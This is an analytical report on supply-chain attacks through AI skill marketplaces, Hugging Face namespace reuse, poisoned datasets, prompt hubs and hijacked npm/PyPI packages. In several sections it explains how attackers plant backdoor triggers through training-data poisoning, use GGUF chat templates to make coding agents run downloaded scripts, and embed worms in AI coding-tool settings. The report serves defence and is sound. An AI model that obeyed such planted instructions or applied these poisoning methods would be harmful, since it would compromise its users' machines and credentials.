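Reputation laundering requires a credible collection, an unchecked item and someone who relies on the collection's credibility when choosing the item. Several of these attacks can be explained without that concept. The 85 brand skills drew their appeal from the companies they impersonated, and the aggregators that listed them had never offered to vet anything. Most of TrojanPony's skills fall in the same category, although the three passes on skills.sh may have reassured anyone who checked the listing. The 20 repositories were hijacked through an account takeover.

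Postmark-mcp was also mainly a case of impersonation, since people installed it believing it was Postmark's server. Its 15 clean versions gave it a further reputation of its own, which it had in a sense earned. A user who trusted it just because npm is a well-known registry would have been a victim of reputation laundering too, but no report describes how users decided to install it.

ClawHavoc comes closer. A skill with a name like youtube-summarize doesn't imitate any particular publisher, so its listing on ClawHub, OpenClaw's own marketplace, was one of the few reasons to trust it. ClawHub was too new to have earned much credibility, and what it had came largely from OpenClaw's popularity. The third condition remains an inference, because none of the investigators interviewed victims. The 29 skills with names resembling ClawHub's were ordinary typosquatting.

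The second condition is harder to apply to cases after ClawHub started scanning. Its scanners checked the TradingView skill for malware and gave the wrong result, a failure that better scanners could fix. The financial adviser with the hidden commissions is a better example of laundering. The scanners looked for malicious code and nobody checked whether the advice was honest, but a user could reasonably have assumed that a listing in a screened marketplace meant both had been checked.

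The Paperclip skills combined the two. They began as an imitation of a real project, then gained a standing independent of its makers by ranking high on the skills.sh trending list. If the early installs came from real users, the harmless version reached that rank legitimately and the altered version inherited it. If the attacker produced those installs, the popularity was fake from the start. Either way, a scan on 5 July would have found nothing wrong, but checking whether the publisher was Paperclip's maker would have stopped the listing that day.

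## How do models, datasets and prompts gain trust from hubs and catalogs?

Anyone who checked the publisher of the copied Paperclip skills could have avoided them. That check is less reliable for AI models, because a publisher's name on Hugging Face can pass to a stranger. Google and Microsoft have offered their cloud customers models under names whose owners had left Hugging Face.

### A name that changes hands

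*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report for Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, explains that programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its publisher's name and its own name. Two publishers cannot hold the same name at once, but when one deleted its account, anyone could register the name.

The report illustrates the danger with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. Developers write the model's name into their programs. DentalAI then closes its account, and a stranger registers the account name and uploads a different model under the original model's name. The next time the programs download the model, they get the stranger's version.

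In this version, someone may notice that the programs fail between the deletion and the takeover. After a company sale, there may be no such gap. Suppose a second company buys DentalAI and moves the models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. If the buyer then deletes the empty DentalAI account and a stranger registers the name, the redirect stops and the stranger's model replaces the real one without interruption.

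Another security vendor had described the redirect problem two years earlier. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* reports that the company's researchers renamed one of their own accounts and saw the old name become available. They then searched archived copies of Hugging Face's pages and found tens of accounts with the same weakness. One was sberbank-ai, the former name of ai-forever, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

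Accounts differ on how Hugging Face protected old names. According to The Information, the company said it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models and datasets. Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023), an early version of Legit's post, describes a blocklist staff maintained by hand. Either way, the protection did not cover sberbank-ai until Legit reported it.

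### Inside two cloud catalogs

Saraf and Balassiano also looked at companies that offer Hugging Face models in their own products. Customers of Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building AI systems, can deploy many Hugging Face models from a catalog called Model Garden. The researchers searched the catalog for models whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face and found several that Google still marked as verified.

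They registered one of the missing publishers' names and uploaded a model under the old title, with a program inside that gave them remote control of the machine running it. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they got into its container, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, where they gained the permissions of the deployed model. Those permissions could give an attacker initial access to a customer's Azure account. They later removed the harmful code from both models.

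Google displayed a green check mark beside models it had verified could run on Vertex AI. The mark was accurate for the original model, but it did not cover safety, and it remained after the publisher was gone. The new owner of the name also gained the original publisher's reputation without earning it.

The researchers found the same weakness in Kaggle, Google's data science site, and in thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, some with many stars. The risky model names appeared in example notebooks and default settings as well as in the main code, so a person could fetch one of these models without having chosen it.

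The two demonstrations are strong evidence that the method worked. It is largely unclear how often anyone has used it, because the report describes no criminal case and gives only "several" and "thousands" instead of exact counts. Palo Alto Networks also sells security assessments for AI systems, and the report advertises them.

### What the platforms have changed

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks every day for models whose publishers have disappeared, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. This closes the route that the researchers used, but an attacker might still be able to act between two daily checks. And if the check tests only whether a publisher exists, a name that a stranger has already taken over will pass.

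Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face Models* describes a separate daily malware scan that removes flagged models from the gallery. It says that a supported model has passed tests and can run on Vertex AI, but adds that "we don't guarantee the absence of vulnerabilities or malicious code". A Google Cloud announcement promises that any Hugging Face model in the catalog will be "scanned and validated" with the company's security tools. The two statements are compatible, but a customer who saw only the announcement would probably expect more than the help page offers.

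Microsoft's protections used to depend on how a model reached Azure. In 2024 Dang, a vice-president at the security firm HiddenLayer, wrote that HiddenLayer scanned models in Azure's catalog but not those that customers imported directly from Hugging Face. Microsoft later wrote that its own scanning before release covered only its "highest-visibility models" and conceded that no scan can catch every malicious action.

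The rules for Azure's Hugging Face models became stricter in May 2025. Hugging Face (2025) announced a collection of more than 10,000 models that had passed its security tests, used the safetensors format and needed no extra code from the publisher. Microsoft (2025) described them all as scanned "to be safe from vulnerabilities". Saraf and Balassiano do not date their Azure test. The new rules may have stopped models like theirs if the test took place before May. If it took place later, the checks had evidently covered the original files and not the ones that Azure fetched on the day of the test.

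Hugging Face (2026) explained in July that for Foundry Managed Compute, then in preview, Microsoft downloads each model once, checks it and stores its own copy for customers' deployments. Someone who later takes over the publisher's name therefore cannot swap the model. The announcement does not mention Unit 42's finding, and Microsoft may have had other reasons for this arrangement, such as letting customers run models on private networks.

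Copying a model keeps its contents from changing but can't show that the right person published it. If an impostor had taken over a name before the download, Microsoft would store the impostor's model. One of Microsoft's checks compares the numbers with the published model card, the page that describes the model, but the impostor would write that page too. The ban on outside code would still block the simplest attacks, including one like Unit 42's.

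It is harder to tell what Hugging Face has changed on its own site. *Model Namespace Reuse* reported that its researchers had discussed the problem with the company and that the risk still existed. In mid-2026 a user asked in the company's forum about renaming an organization (*How to change your username*). The longest reply came from someone outside the company, who found documented redirects for single models that move but no public rule on whether an organization's old name stays reserved. One user's failed search is weak evidence that no such rule exists, and Hugging Face may have tightened its practice without announcing it.

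*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) measured a related weakness in the small applications that people host on Hugging Face and embed in other websites. An application's direct web address joins the publisher's name and the application's name with a hyphen, so the application fox-game from the publisher red would have the same address as the application game from the publisher red-fox. Once an owner deletes an application, somebody else can claim its address without taking over the publisher's name.

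Of the 938,602 applications in the study, 47% had a hyphen in their names. Owners deleted 5,069 applications during 30 days of monitoring in April and May 2025. The researchers found nine outside websites that still embedded a deleted application with a hyphenated name, and they regard nine as a minimum. Visitors to those sites would have had no reason to think about Hugging Face.

Pinning would not have stopped AIR, but it does protect against a reclaimed model name. The stranger's new repository doesn't contain the pinned version, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. Legit reports that Hugging Face recommends pinning. It only works if developers do it in advance, and someone who copies an example from a notebook may not know it's necessary.

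### The fake Privacy Filter

An attacker can also use a new account name instead of an abandoned one. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May a copy from an account called Open-OSS was trending on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it reached first place, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

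The copy's description repeated OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was in the setup steps, which told the user to run a file from the collection. That file pretended to load a model, then fetched a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. On other systems the theft failed without any message. The attacker kept the fetched instructions on a public text-sharing site and could change them without touching the listing, much as AIR had done with its documentation page.

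HiddenLayer concluded that the attacker had almost certainly inflated the like and download counts. Of the 667 accounts that liked the copy, 504 had names made up of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 used an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only 10 fitted neither pattern. The names don't prove that one person controlled all 657 accounts, but ordinary users would be unlikely to produce such a uniform set. The downloads would have had to average nearly four a second for 18 hours.

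The number of people who ran the file is unknown. HiddenLayer sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in alarming cases, but Hugging Face confirmed that the copy broke its rules and removed it. Investigators found that some of the accounts that had liked the copy also followed another account, anthfu, which had uploaded six collections with nearly the same harmful file on 24 April. The Hacker News (2026) notes that one web address in the attack had also served a program connected to an earlier campaign on npm.

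The copy borrowed the reputations of both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Its text linked it to OpenAI, which readers could have checked by looking at the namespace, since the real model is published under openai. It gained Hugging Face's reputation by appearing on the trending list, which reflects activity on the site but which readers may take as a recommendation. Later visitors who saw it in first place had no easy way to learn that so many of its likes came from accounts with machine-like names.

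Popularity on Hugging Face also affects what cloud companies offer. Google automatically adds the latest and most popular Hugging Face models to its catalog, and Microsoft's selection begins with trending ones. Neither HiddenLayer nor The Hacker News reports that the fake Privacy Filter reached a cloud catalog, and Microsoft's rule against outside code should have kept it out of Microsoft's. But an attacker could use fake likes to get a model that satisfies the rules into a respected catalog.

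### Test models with no model inside

A later campaign relied less on a famous product. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious collections under seven Hugging Face accounts. The collections posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a real family of models. The campaign began in September 2026 and targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards.

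The most popular collection held no model. If the user allowed the software to run the code supplied with it, a hidden program started mining cryptocurrency for the attacker. By 28 October the collection had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. The scanners on Hugging Face, from Protect AI and JFrog, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed the hidden program.

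Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, deleted the accounts after complaints. This evidently did little to slow the attacker, who returned within days with 19 more collections. When Antipov wrote, Hugging Face had blocked the main collection, but a copy under another account was still available.

The proceeds were also small, about $5,000 by Pluto Security's estimate. The researchers warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. They saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. The small sum suggests that many downloads never led to lasting infections. However, some versions also gave the attacker a way to control the server, and mining earnings do not measure that harm.

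### Datasets: the licence and the links

A dataset on Hugging Face also carries its publisher's name, and Legit Security found that the name takeover worked for datasets as it did for models. Legit's Caspi told The Information that an attacker could use the takeover to feed poisoned data into other people's products. Two older problems with datasets can arise without a stolen name or a fake popularity count.

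A dataset's licence sets out what other people may do with the data. It might, for instance, allow research but forbid commercial products. On a hosting site, the licence is usually filled in by the uploader, who may have collected the data from other people's work. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and legal experts, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and compared the original terms with those on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the error rate was above 50%. The stated terms were often more permissive than the original ones.

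A company that trusted such a page could build a product on data it had no right to use, even if every file was authentic and free of malware. This can happen without anyone lying, because a volunteer tidying up a dataset may choose the wrong license from a menu, and every later copy can repeat the mistake.

Licence terms also seem to disappear further along the chain. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt and colleagues followed licences from datasets and models on Hugging Face into software on GitHub. In about 35% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive terms and released their software under looser ones. The 2023 audit measured something different, so comparing the two cannot show whether licences on the hosting sites have become more accurate.

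Cloud catalogs could also add to the trust a model receives. Microsoft reviews the licence of each model in its Hugging Face collection against its own policy and displays the details in the catalog. This review catches a licence that forbids distribution, but it would not necessarily catch a permissive licence that the uploader had no right to grant. If it missed one, the mistaken terms would appear in a catalog with Microsoft's name on it.

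The other problem affects datasets that consist mainly of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and users download the images from the original websites. The curators filtered the content that existed when they made the list. Like AIR's skill, though, the list points to material that other people control, so someone who downloads the images two years later gets whatever is at those addresses then.

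*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) examined datasets distributed as lists of image addresses. Some of the listed websites had closed, and their domain names were for sale. A buyer could put new images at the old addresses, and everyone who downloaded the dataset afterward would receive them. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

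"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" also describes an attack on datasets made from periodic copies of Wikipedia. An attacker who knew when the next copy was due could make a false edit shortly before it. Volunteer editors might correct the article within minutes, but the copy would keep the error.

One defence is to publish a hash of each image with the link, so that a downloader can reject any image that has changed. This also rejects images with harmless changes, such as those a website has made smaller.

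In 2023 it was unclear how much damage such a small share could do to a large model. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make text models of very different sizes respond to a secret phrase with nonsense. The number stayed roughly constant as the training data grew, so a tiny share of a very large dataset may be enough. But nonsense is a mild effect, and the experiment used text while LAION holds images, so it doesn't show that $60 would have been enough to make an image model harmful.

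### Prompts: a thin record

Prompts have their own hubs, where people publish instructions for others to copy. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, runs one of the best known. In June 2025 Noma Security reported a flaw there that it called AgentSmith. Users could publish a whole agent with its settings, one of which could route the agent's traffic through an outsider's server. Anyone who tried such an agent with their own OpenAI key would send the key, and everything they typed or uploaded, through that server.

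The agent could look and work normally because the outside server passed the messages on. LangChain had fixed the flaw in November 2024, seven months before Noma published its account, and added a warning for people who copy an agent with such a setting. Noma's case was a demonstration by researchers. The danger lay in the settings that came with the prompt, so even a well-written prompt could have carried it.

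This is the best-documented case from a prompt hub, and there are few comparable ones. Attackers may have had better targets, such as skills, which can direct an agent to open files when a plain prompt cannot. Harm from prompts may also be hard to recognize. If a prompt quietly favoured one brand of medicine, most users would probably take the result for an ordinary answer from the model. Neither explanation can be ruled out without a systematic study of what the hubs contain.

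The evidence is firmer for attacks through instructions inside model files. GGUF, a common format for running models on a personal computer, includes a chat template, a small script that the software applies to every prompt. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan by the security firm malspark of all 3.27 million public model collections on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads in total by 27 November.

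Two of the five models held a hidden Windows program that would give an attacker remote control. The program did nothing until 26 November, when the publisher updated the template so that the model's replies would launch it. The other three models' templates directed coding agents to download and run a script. All five were "uncensored" versions, which people seek out from unknown publishers because the original makers don't supply them.

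malspark's headline counts the downloads as victims, but anyone who took one of the first two models before 26 November received the hidden program without the instruction that starts it. Five in 3.27 million is also not the rate of malicious models on Hugging Face, since the five all belong to one file format and Pluto Security's fakes worked in another way. The case does show that a person can download a model for its abilities and receive someone else's instructions with it, although no prompt hub was involved.

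### What each listing lends

The cases differ in what the chooser was led to believe, and so in what would have corrected the belief.

| Case | What the chooser could take for granted | What would have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed publisher name in a cloud catalog | Safety, and the original authorship | The hash of the version that the catalog had tested |
| Fake Privacy Filter | OpenAI's authorship | The namespace on OpenAI's own release page |
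| Dataset with a wrong licence | Legal permission | The original author's terms |
| Dataset made of links | The quality of the images | Hashes from the day of curation |
| Shared agent on LangChain's hub | Safety | The settings that came with the prompt |

A correct answer about one property can mislead people about another. Confirming that OpenAI published a model does not show how its training data was licensed, and a scan that finds no malware does not show who wrote the file. Authorship is probably the easiest of these properties to establish by technical means, because a publisher can sign a file. Legal status is among the hardest, because it may depend on a contract or on permission given years earlier, which a scanner cannot detect.

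Some problems also take longer to notice than others. Stolen passwords may cause trouble within days, but a wrong licence can go unnoticed until the rights holder complains. By then, a company may have trained several products on the data. Even if nobody complains, the original author has lost control of the work.

Quality has the weakest evidence, though it may be the property people most often want. Microsoft tests each model in its Hugging Face collection for "performance", which in its announcement means speed and the number of requests the model can handle. A buyer could take the word to mean accurate answers. In a security post, Microsoft tells customers to test every model within their complete system to see whether it suits their use.

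## What do the incidents on npm and PyPI show?

npm and PyPI have dealt with malicious uploads for much longer than any hub for models or skills. Their worst incidents mostly did not start with an unknown author slipping a bad item into a good collection. Instead, an attacker took control of a package that developers already had good reason to trust and published a new version of it.

### One installation, many packages

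A package is a bundle of code that other programs can use, and most packages rely on others, called dependencies. Suppose a developer installs a tool for building a booking website, and the tool needs one library for handling dates and another for fetching data. The installer downloads both, then their dependencies, and so on, so installing one package may bring in several hundred. By trusting the tool, the developer also trusts everyone its author trusted, most of whom are strangers to the developer.

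Two features of this process help attackers. A package usually specifies a range of versions for each dependency, such as a particular version or any later compatible one, so the same request can bring in different code tomorrow. Developers can prevent this with a lock file, which pins every package to an exact version and hash. Packages can also include install scripts, which run during setup. Until July 2026, npm ran these scripts automatically. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) notes that this included scripts from every indirect dependency. According to Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026), each installation gave every package in the dependency tree control of the machine. A malicious package could therefore act at once, even if the developer's program never used it.

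### A maintainer who gave the package away

By 2018 Dominic Tarr no longer used event-stream, a popular JavaScript library he had written. A stranger offered to maintain it, and Tarr gave them the publishing rights. In September the new maintainer added a small, harmless dependency. A second version of that dependency, released on 5 October, contained hidden code meant to steal from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet app built with event-stream. Because event-stream accepted later versions of the dependency, new installations picked up the malicious one without any further change to event-stream.

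The code did nothing outside Copay, which probably helps explain why it lasted about seven weeks. Users found it while investigating a warning about an outdated function, and npm removed it on 26 November. The attacker did not need to steal a password, because Tarr willingly handed over the library and, with it, a good record the attacker had not earned. Users had no obvious sign that the maintainer had changed.

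### Stolen accounts

Josh Junon maintained the npm packages chalk, which colours text in a programmer's terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. On 8 September 2025 Junon received an email that seemed to come from npm and asked for an update to the account's two-factor login. The link led to a fake site, and the attacker used the details Junon entered there to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The added code redirected cryptocurrency payments made in a web browser. npm and Junon removed most of the versions in about two hours, and the attacker seems to have made very little money.

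The attack on axios, a library that programs use to exchange data with websites, took more preparation. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, described it in an account that Solar Designer (2026) copied to the oss-security mailing list. About two weeks before the attack, somebody posing as a company's founder invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what looked like its staff. During a later video meeting with what appeared to be several people, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The "update" he installed gave the attacker remote control of the computer and access to his npm account.

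The attacker published two bad versions on 31 March 2026, the first at 00:21 UTC. United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* adds that the attacker changed the account's registered email address. Users noticed around 01:00 and posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete them. A colleague of Saayman's then contacted npm, which removed the versions at 03:15.

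According to VentureBeat, the security firm Huntress confirmed that at least 135 of its customers' systems were compromised during those three hours, the first of them 89 seconds after publication. This is one of the few counts of actual victims in any of these incidents. It is a minimum, since it covers only one firm's customers, and it gives little indication of the total.

Microsoft (2026) attributes the axios attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that steals cryptocurrency, and blames the same group for a June attack on Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. The attacker gained publishing rights through one maintainer's account and released new versions of more than 100 Mastra packages. The only change in the main package was a new dependency whose name resembled that of a popular date library. As with event-stream, the dependency's first version was clean. The harmful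 version came 18 hours later, less than 20 minutes before the new Mastra packages.

*Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*, by the security vendor Penligent, summarizes Mastra's own report. Mastra counted 116 malicious packages, while security firms counted between 141 and 145 because they included different things. Mastra learned of the attack about two and a half hours after it began and had withdrawn or flagged every bad version within six hours.

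Sources disagree about how the attacker got in. Corneci (2026), in *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope*, a post for Snyk, says the attacker used the account of a former contributor whose access nobody had revoked. Mastra reportedly says the account belonged to a current employee who was approached from a hijacked LinkedIn account and then clicked a link during a call. Mastra is better placed to know. The difference matters to other projects because closing old accounts would have prevented the attack only if Corneci is right.

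### Worms that steal the next account

In September 2025, within days of the chalk attack, a program called Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm without an attacker choosing each victim. When a developer installed an infected package, it searched the computer for passwords and access tokens. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it released infected versions of that developer's packages, which infected the computers of people who installed them. GitHub removed more than 500 packages. A second version in November infected nearly 800 and put stolen secrets in more than 25,000 public GitHub repositories.

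The worm published infected versions of packages from each victim's own account, so they appeared under a real name with a real history. Even a ten-year-old package with a careful author could have an infected version published this way.

Relatives of the worm continued to appear in 2026. On 1 June, according to Unit 42, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's packages, which had about 80,000 downloads a week. A much larger wave, ChainDrop, began on 4 August with keyv, a storage library. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account, added malicious files to the project and had its normal build process publish the result. The bad versions therefore carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements that, in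 this case, accurately recorded where and how the packages were built.

Counts for ChainDrop vary widely. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), on the Russian site linux.org.ru, gives 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* relays a higher figure from the security vendor Aikido. Part of the gap may come from counting releases or packages, and part from counting on different days. ChainDrop also wrote itself into the settings of AI coding tools, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, to stay on an infected computer. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes another worm of the same family, which turned up in a single package, tensorlake, in October.

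### A free name that PyTorch had not reserved

Attackers have also caused serious incidents without taking over someone else's account. In December 2022, the test builds of PyTorch, a toolkit for building models, relied on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI until an attacker did so on 25 December. The standard installer checked both places and chose the copy on PyPI. This technique is called dependency confusion. By 30 December, when PyTorch warned its users, people had downloaded the malicious copy about 2,300 times. It collected files and access keys from their machines.

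PyTorch's ordinary releases were safe because they did not use torchtriton. The project renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. The attacker had needed only a new account, but the malicious package got its credibility from PyTorch, whose own installation list included it by name.

### AI tools as targets

Ultralytics publishes widely used software for recognizing objects in images. On 4 December 2024 an attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated build process, and the official process produced a package that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Checking that the package came from the real project would not have protected users, because it did come from there. The project replaced it the next day with another version that was also infected. Two more infected versions followed on 7 December, uploaded with an old access token that the attacker had evidently taken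 during the first break-in.

In March 2026, an attacker compromised LiteLLM, which lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. Computers that run it therefore often hold keys to several paid services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that a token for publishing LiteLLM leaked through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner. On 24 March the attacker used the token to release two versions that stole credentials. Three days later the same happened to telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring software, stresses that both were the genuine projects, not look-alikes.

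FutureSearch, an AI research firm, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the problem to PyPI. Someone using the LiteLLM owner's GitHub account closed the public discussion of the attack, and hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with junk. As with axios, the attacker had also taken control of the place where users would normally look for a warning.

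The table compares how many people each incident could have reached and how long the malicious versions stayed available. Most download figures are for the packages' normal traffic, because registries seldom publish counts for the malicious versions alone. The figures for torchtriton and LiteLLM are downloads of the malicious versions.

| Incident | Date | Downloads | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
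| event-stream | October to November 2018 | About 2 million a week | About 7 weeks |
| torchtriton | December 2022 | About 2,300 malicious | Up to 5 days |
| Ultralytics | December 2024 | About 60 million since its launch | About 12 hours for the longest-lived version |
| chalk, debug and 16 others | 8 September 2025 | More than 2 billion a week | About 2 hours for most |
| Shai-Hulud, first wave | September 2025 | More than 500 packages | Varied by package |
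| Shai-Hulud, second wave | November 2025 | Nearly 800 packages | Varied by package |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | More than 119,000 malicious | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| axios | 31 March 2026 | More than 100 million a week | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| Mastra | 17 June 2026 (UTC) | About 4 million a month for its core package | Under 6 hours |
| ChainDrop | August 2026 | About 2 billion a month | Varied by package |

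### Did the registries' defences work?

PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024, and npm tightened its own rules after the attacks of September 2025. Two-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It stops an attacker who has only a password, and it has probably prevented many thefts that nobody reported. In the serious cases, attackers got around it. The attacker who targeted Junon phished the second proof as well as the password. In the axios attack, the intruder worked from the maintainer's own computer, and VentureBeat wrote that the project had already adopted every defence that security experts recommended.

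Access tokens are a larger gap. Automated build systems can't type in a two-factor code, so projects give them a token that works without one. The LiteLLM attacker needed only a token of this kind. Mastra required its maintainers to use two-factor login, but its package settings unintentionally let a token bypass the requirement.

npm has been closing this gap in stages. It revoked its oldest type of long-lived token in December 2025. In GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), published in July, the company said that from early August, tokens that skip the second step would no longer be able to change account settings, and that from about January 2027 they would no longer be able to publish a package without a person's approval. The data company Databricks, whose study EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* describes, found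 that the share of malicious packages hunting for npm tokens peaked at 22% in March 2026 and stayed below 5% from May. This is what one would expect if the tokens had become less useful, although the attackers may simply have changed their tools. In the August wave they took over automated build systems instead.

PyPI has improved mainly by responding faster. Anyone can report a package as malware, and PyPI can quarantine it, which stops people from installing it while staff investigate. Reports from a group of trusted volunteers carry more weight, and enough of them trigger a quarantine automatically. The LiteLLM versions were up for 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report. PyPI received 13 reports in all and quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes after the first one.

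People were downloading the malicious versions of LiteLLM nearly 800 times a minute, so responding an hour sooner would have prevented roughly 47,000 downloads. PyPI calculates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version automatically, so those users received the malicious code without choosing to update.

The automatic system quarantined telnyx without waiting for staff, but it took longer, at 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report. Telnyx has fewer users, so perhaps fewer people were looking. One case of each kind is not enough to tell whether the automatic route is faster. Both responses were much quicker than those in 2018 or 2022. The same volunteers and firms helped PyPI catch the Paperclip attacker's packages within two hours, while the skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks.

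PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from the bad versions of axios, LiteLLM, telnyx, Mastra and Ultralytics, but not from that of event-stream. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so users need a way to make exceptions.

Cooldowns also depend on somebody finding the problem while everyone else waits. If most discoveries come from scanners that read every upload, widespread cooldowns don't delay detection. But if most come from users who install a package and notice something odd, warnings will come later as more people wait. The account of the axios incident mentions outside detections and user complaints at about the same time, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

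### Install scripts, off by default

In June 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running dependencies' install scripts unless a project had approved them. GitHub released version 12 in July with those scripts off by default and two further restrictions on fetching dependencies from outside the registry. According to Robert, the rival installer pnpm had turned dependencies' install scripts off by default about a year and a half earlier.

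The new default will probably help. In the Databricks study, 78% of the compromised versions of legitimate packages had a new or altered install script, against 4% of the packages that attackers created. The default therefore blocks the usual trigger in compromises of legitimate packages, which are the incidents that reach the most people. It would have stopped the axios and Mastra attacks in the form they took, unless developers had approved the scripts.

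So far there is little direct evidence that it has. ChainDrop broke out four weeks after npm 12 was released and still spread through an install script, presumably because many machines were running an older version. Build servers can go a long time without an upgrade. The best test would be to compare infection rates during that wave between users of version 12 and users of older versions.

Attackers can instead put the harmful code in the part of the package that runs when a program uses it. The chalk and debug attacker did this in 2025, so version 12 would have made no difference. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that did the same in September, after recording millions of downloads. The new default still narrows the harm, because a package that a project installs but never uses can no longer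 run its code.

Incident totals are a poor measure of how well npm and PyPI are defended. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report*, from a company that sells data protection, attributes 156 of the 311 incidents with a known registry between January and July 2026 to npm, and 7.1% to PyPI. But npm holds far more packages, and JavaScript projects tend to use more dependencies, so npm would have more incidents even if its defences were as good as PyPI's.

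### Captured identities and borrowed listings

In most of these cases the attacker hijacked a trusted identity. Junon, Saayman and the LiteLLM developers had earned their users' trust over years of honest work. Many of the attackers on AI registries didn't need to hijack an account. One ClawHub user published more than 300 malicious skills under their own account, and the fake Privacy Filter came from a newly invented organization. These attackers borrowed credibility from the place where they were listed, the company they imitated, or both.

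The Databricks figures support the claim about packages. Legitimate packages that attackers had compromised made up 7% of the roughly 5,400 malicious packages published on npm between December 2025 and October 2026, but accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure.

The second figure overstates exposure because the researchers recorded each package's monthly downloads, most of which were of clean versions. For a bad release of axios that lasted three hours, it counts a whole month of downloads. The conclusion still holds after a rough correction. At 100 million downloads a week, axios has about 1.8 million in three hours. If only one in twenty of those fetched a bad version, the attacker reached about 90,000 installations.

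*Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes MALFEX, a campaign in which attackers published eight packages of their own from August 2023 onward. Together, the packages collected 40,000 downloads in about three years.

MALFEX is also a counterexample, showing that people with no stolen identity can survive for years on an old and closely watched registry. Such attacks are not rare, since 93% of the malicious packages in the Databricks study, by number, were the attackers' own creations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* gives a far larger count from the vendor Sonatype, 454,648 new malicious packages across several registries in 2025. The two firms must have counted very different things, but both totals consist overwhelmingly of packages that few people were ever likely to install. New accounts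 are therefore common on npm too, but they reach fewer people there.

Torchtriton is a harder case for the claim, because its author got into the test builds of PyTorch, one of the most important AI toolkits, without capturing an account. The package entered through a dependency list that PyTorch itself maintained. Postmark-mcp, the email server that began copying its users' messages, was an npm package from an apparently ordinary account. In the Mastra attack, the harmful code was in a new package from a new account. That package would have had few users if the attacker had not used the stolen account to add it to more than 100 other packages.

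Attackers have also captured identities in the AI ecosystem. In a demonstration, researchers took over abandoned publisher names on Hugging Face and acquired other people's real track records. In the TrojanPony campaign, criminals used a stolen token to put malicious code in 20 repositories belonging to an honest developer. Attackers who compromised the AI tools Ultralytics, LiteLLM and Mastra used the same methods as other attackers on npm and PyPI. Whether a component has to do with AI seems to matter less than how people find it and how updates reach them.

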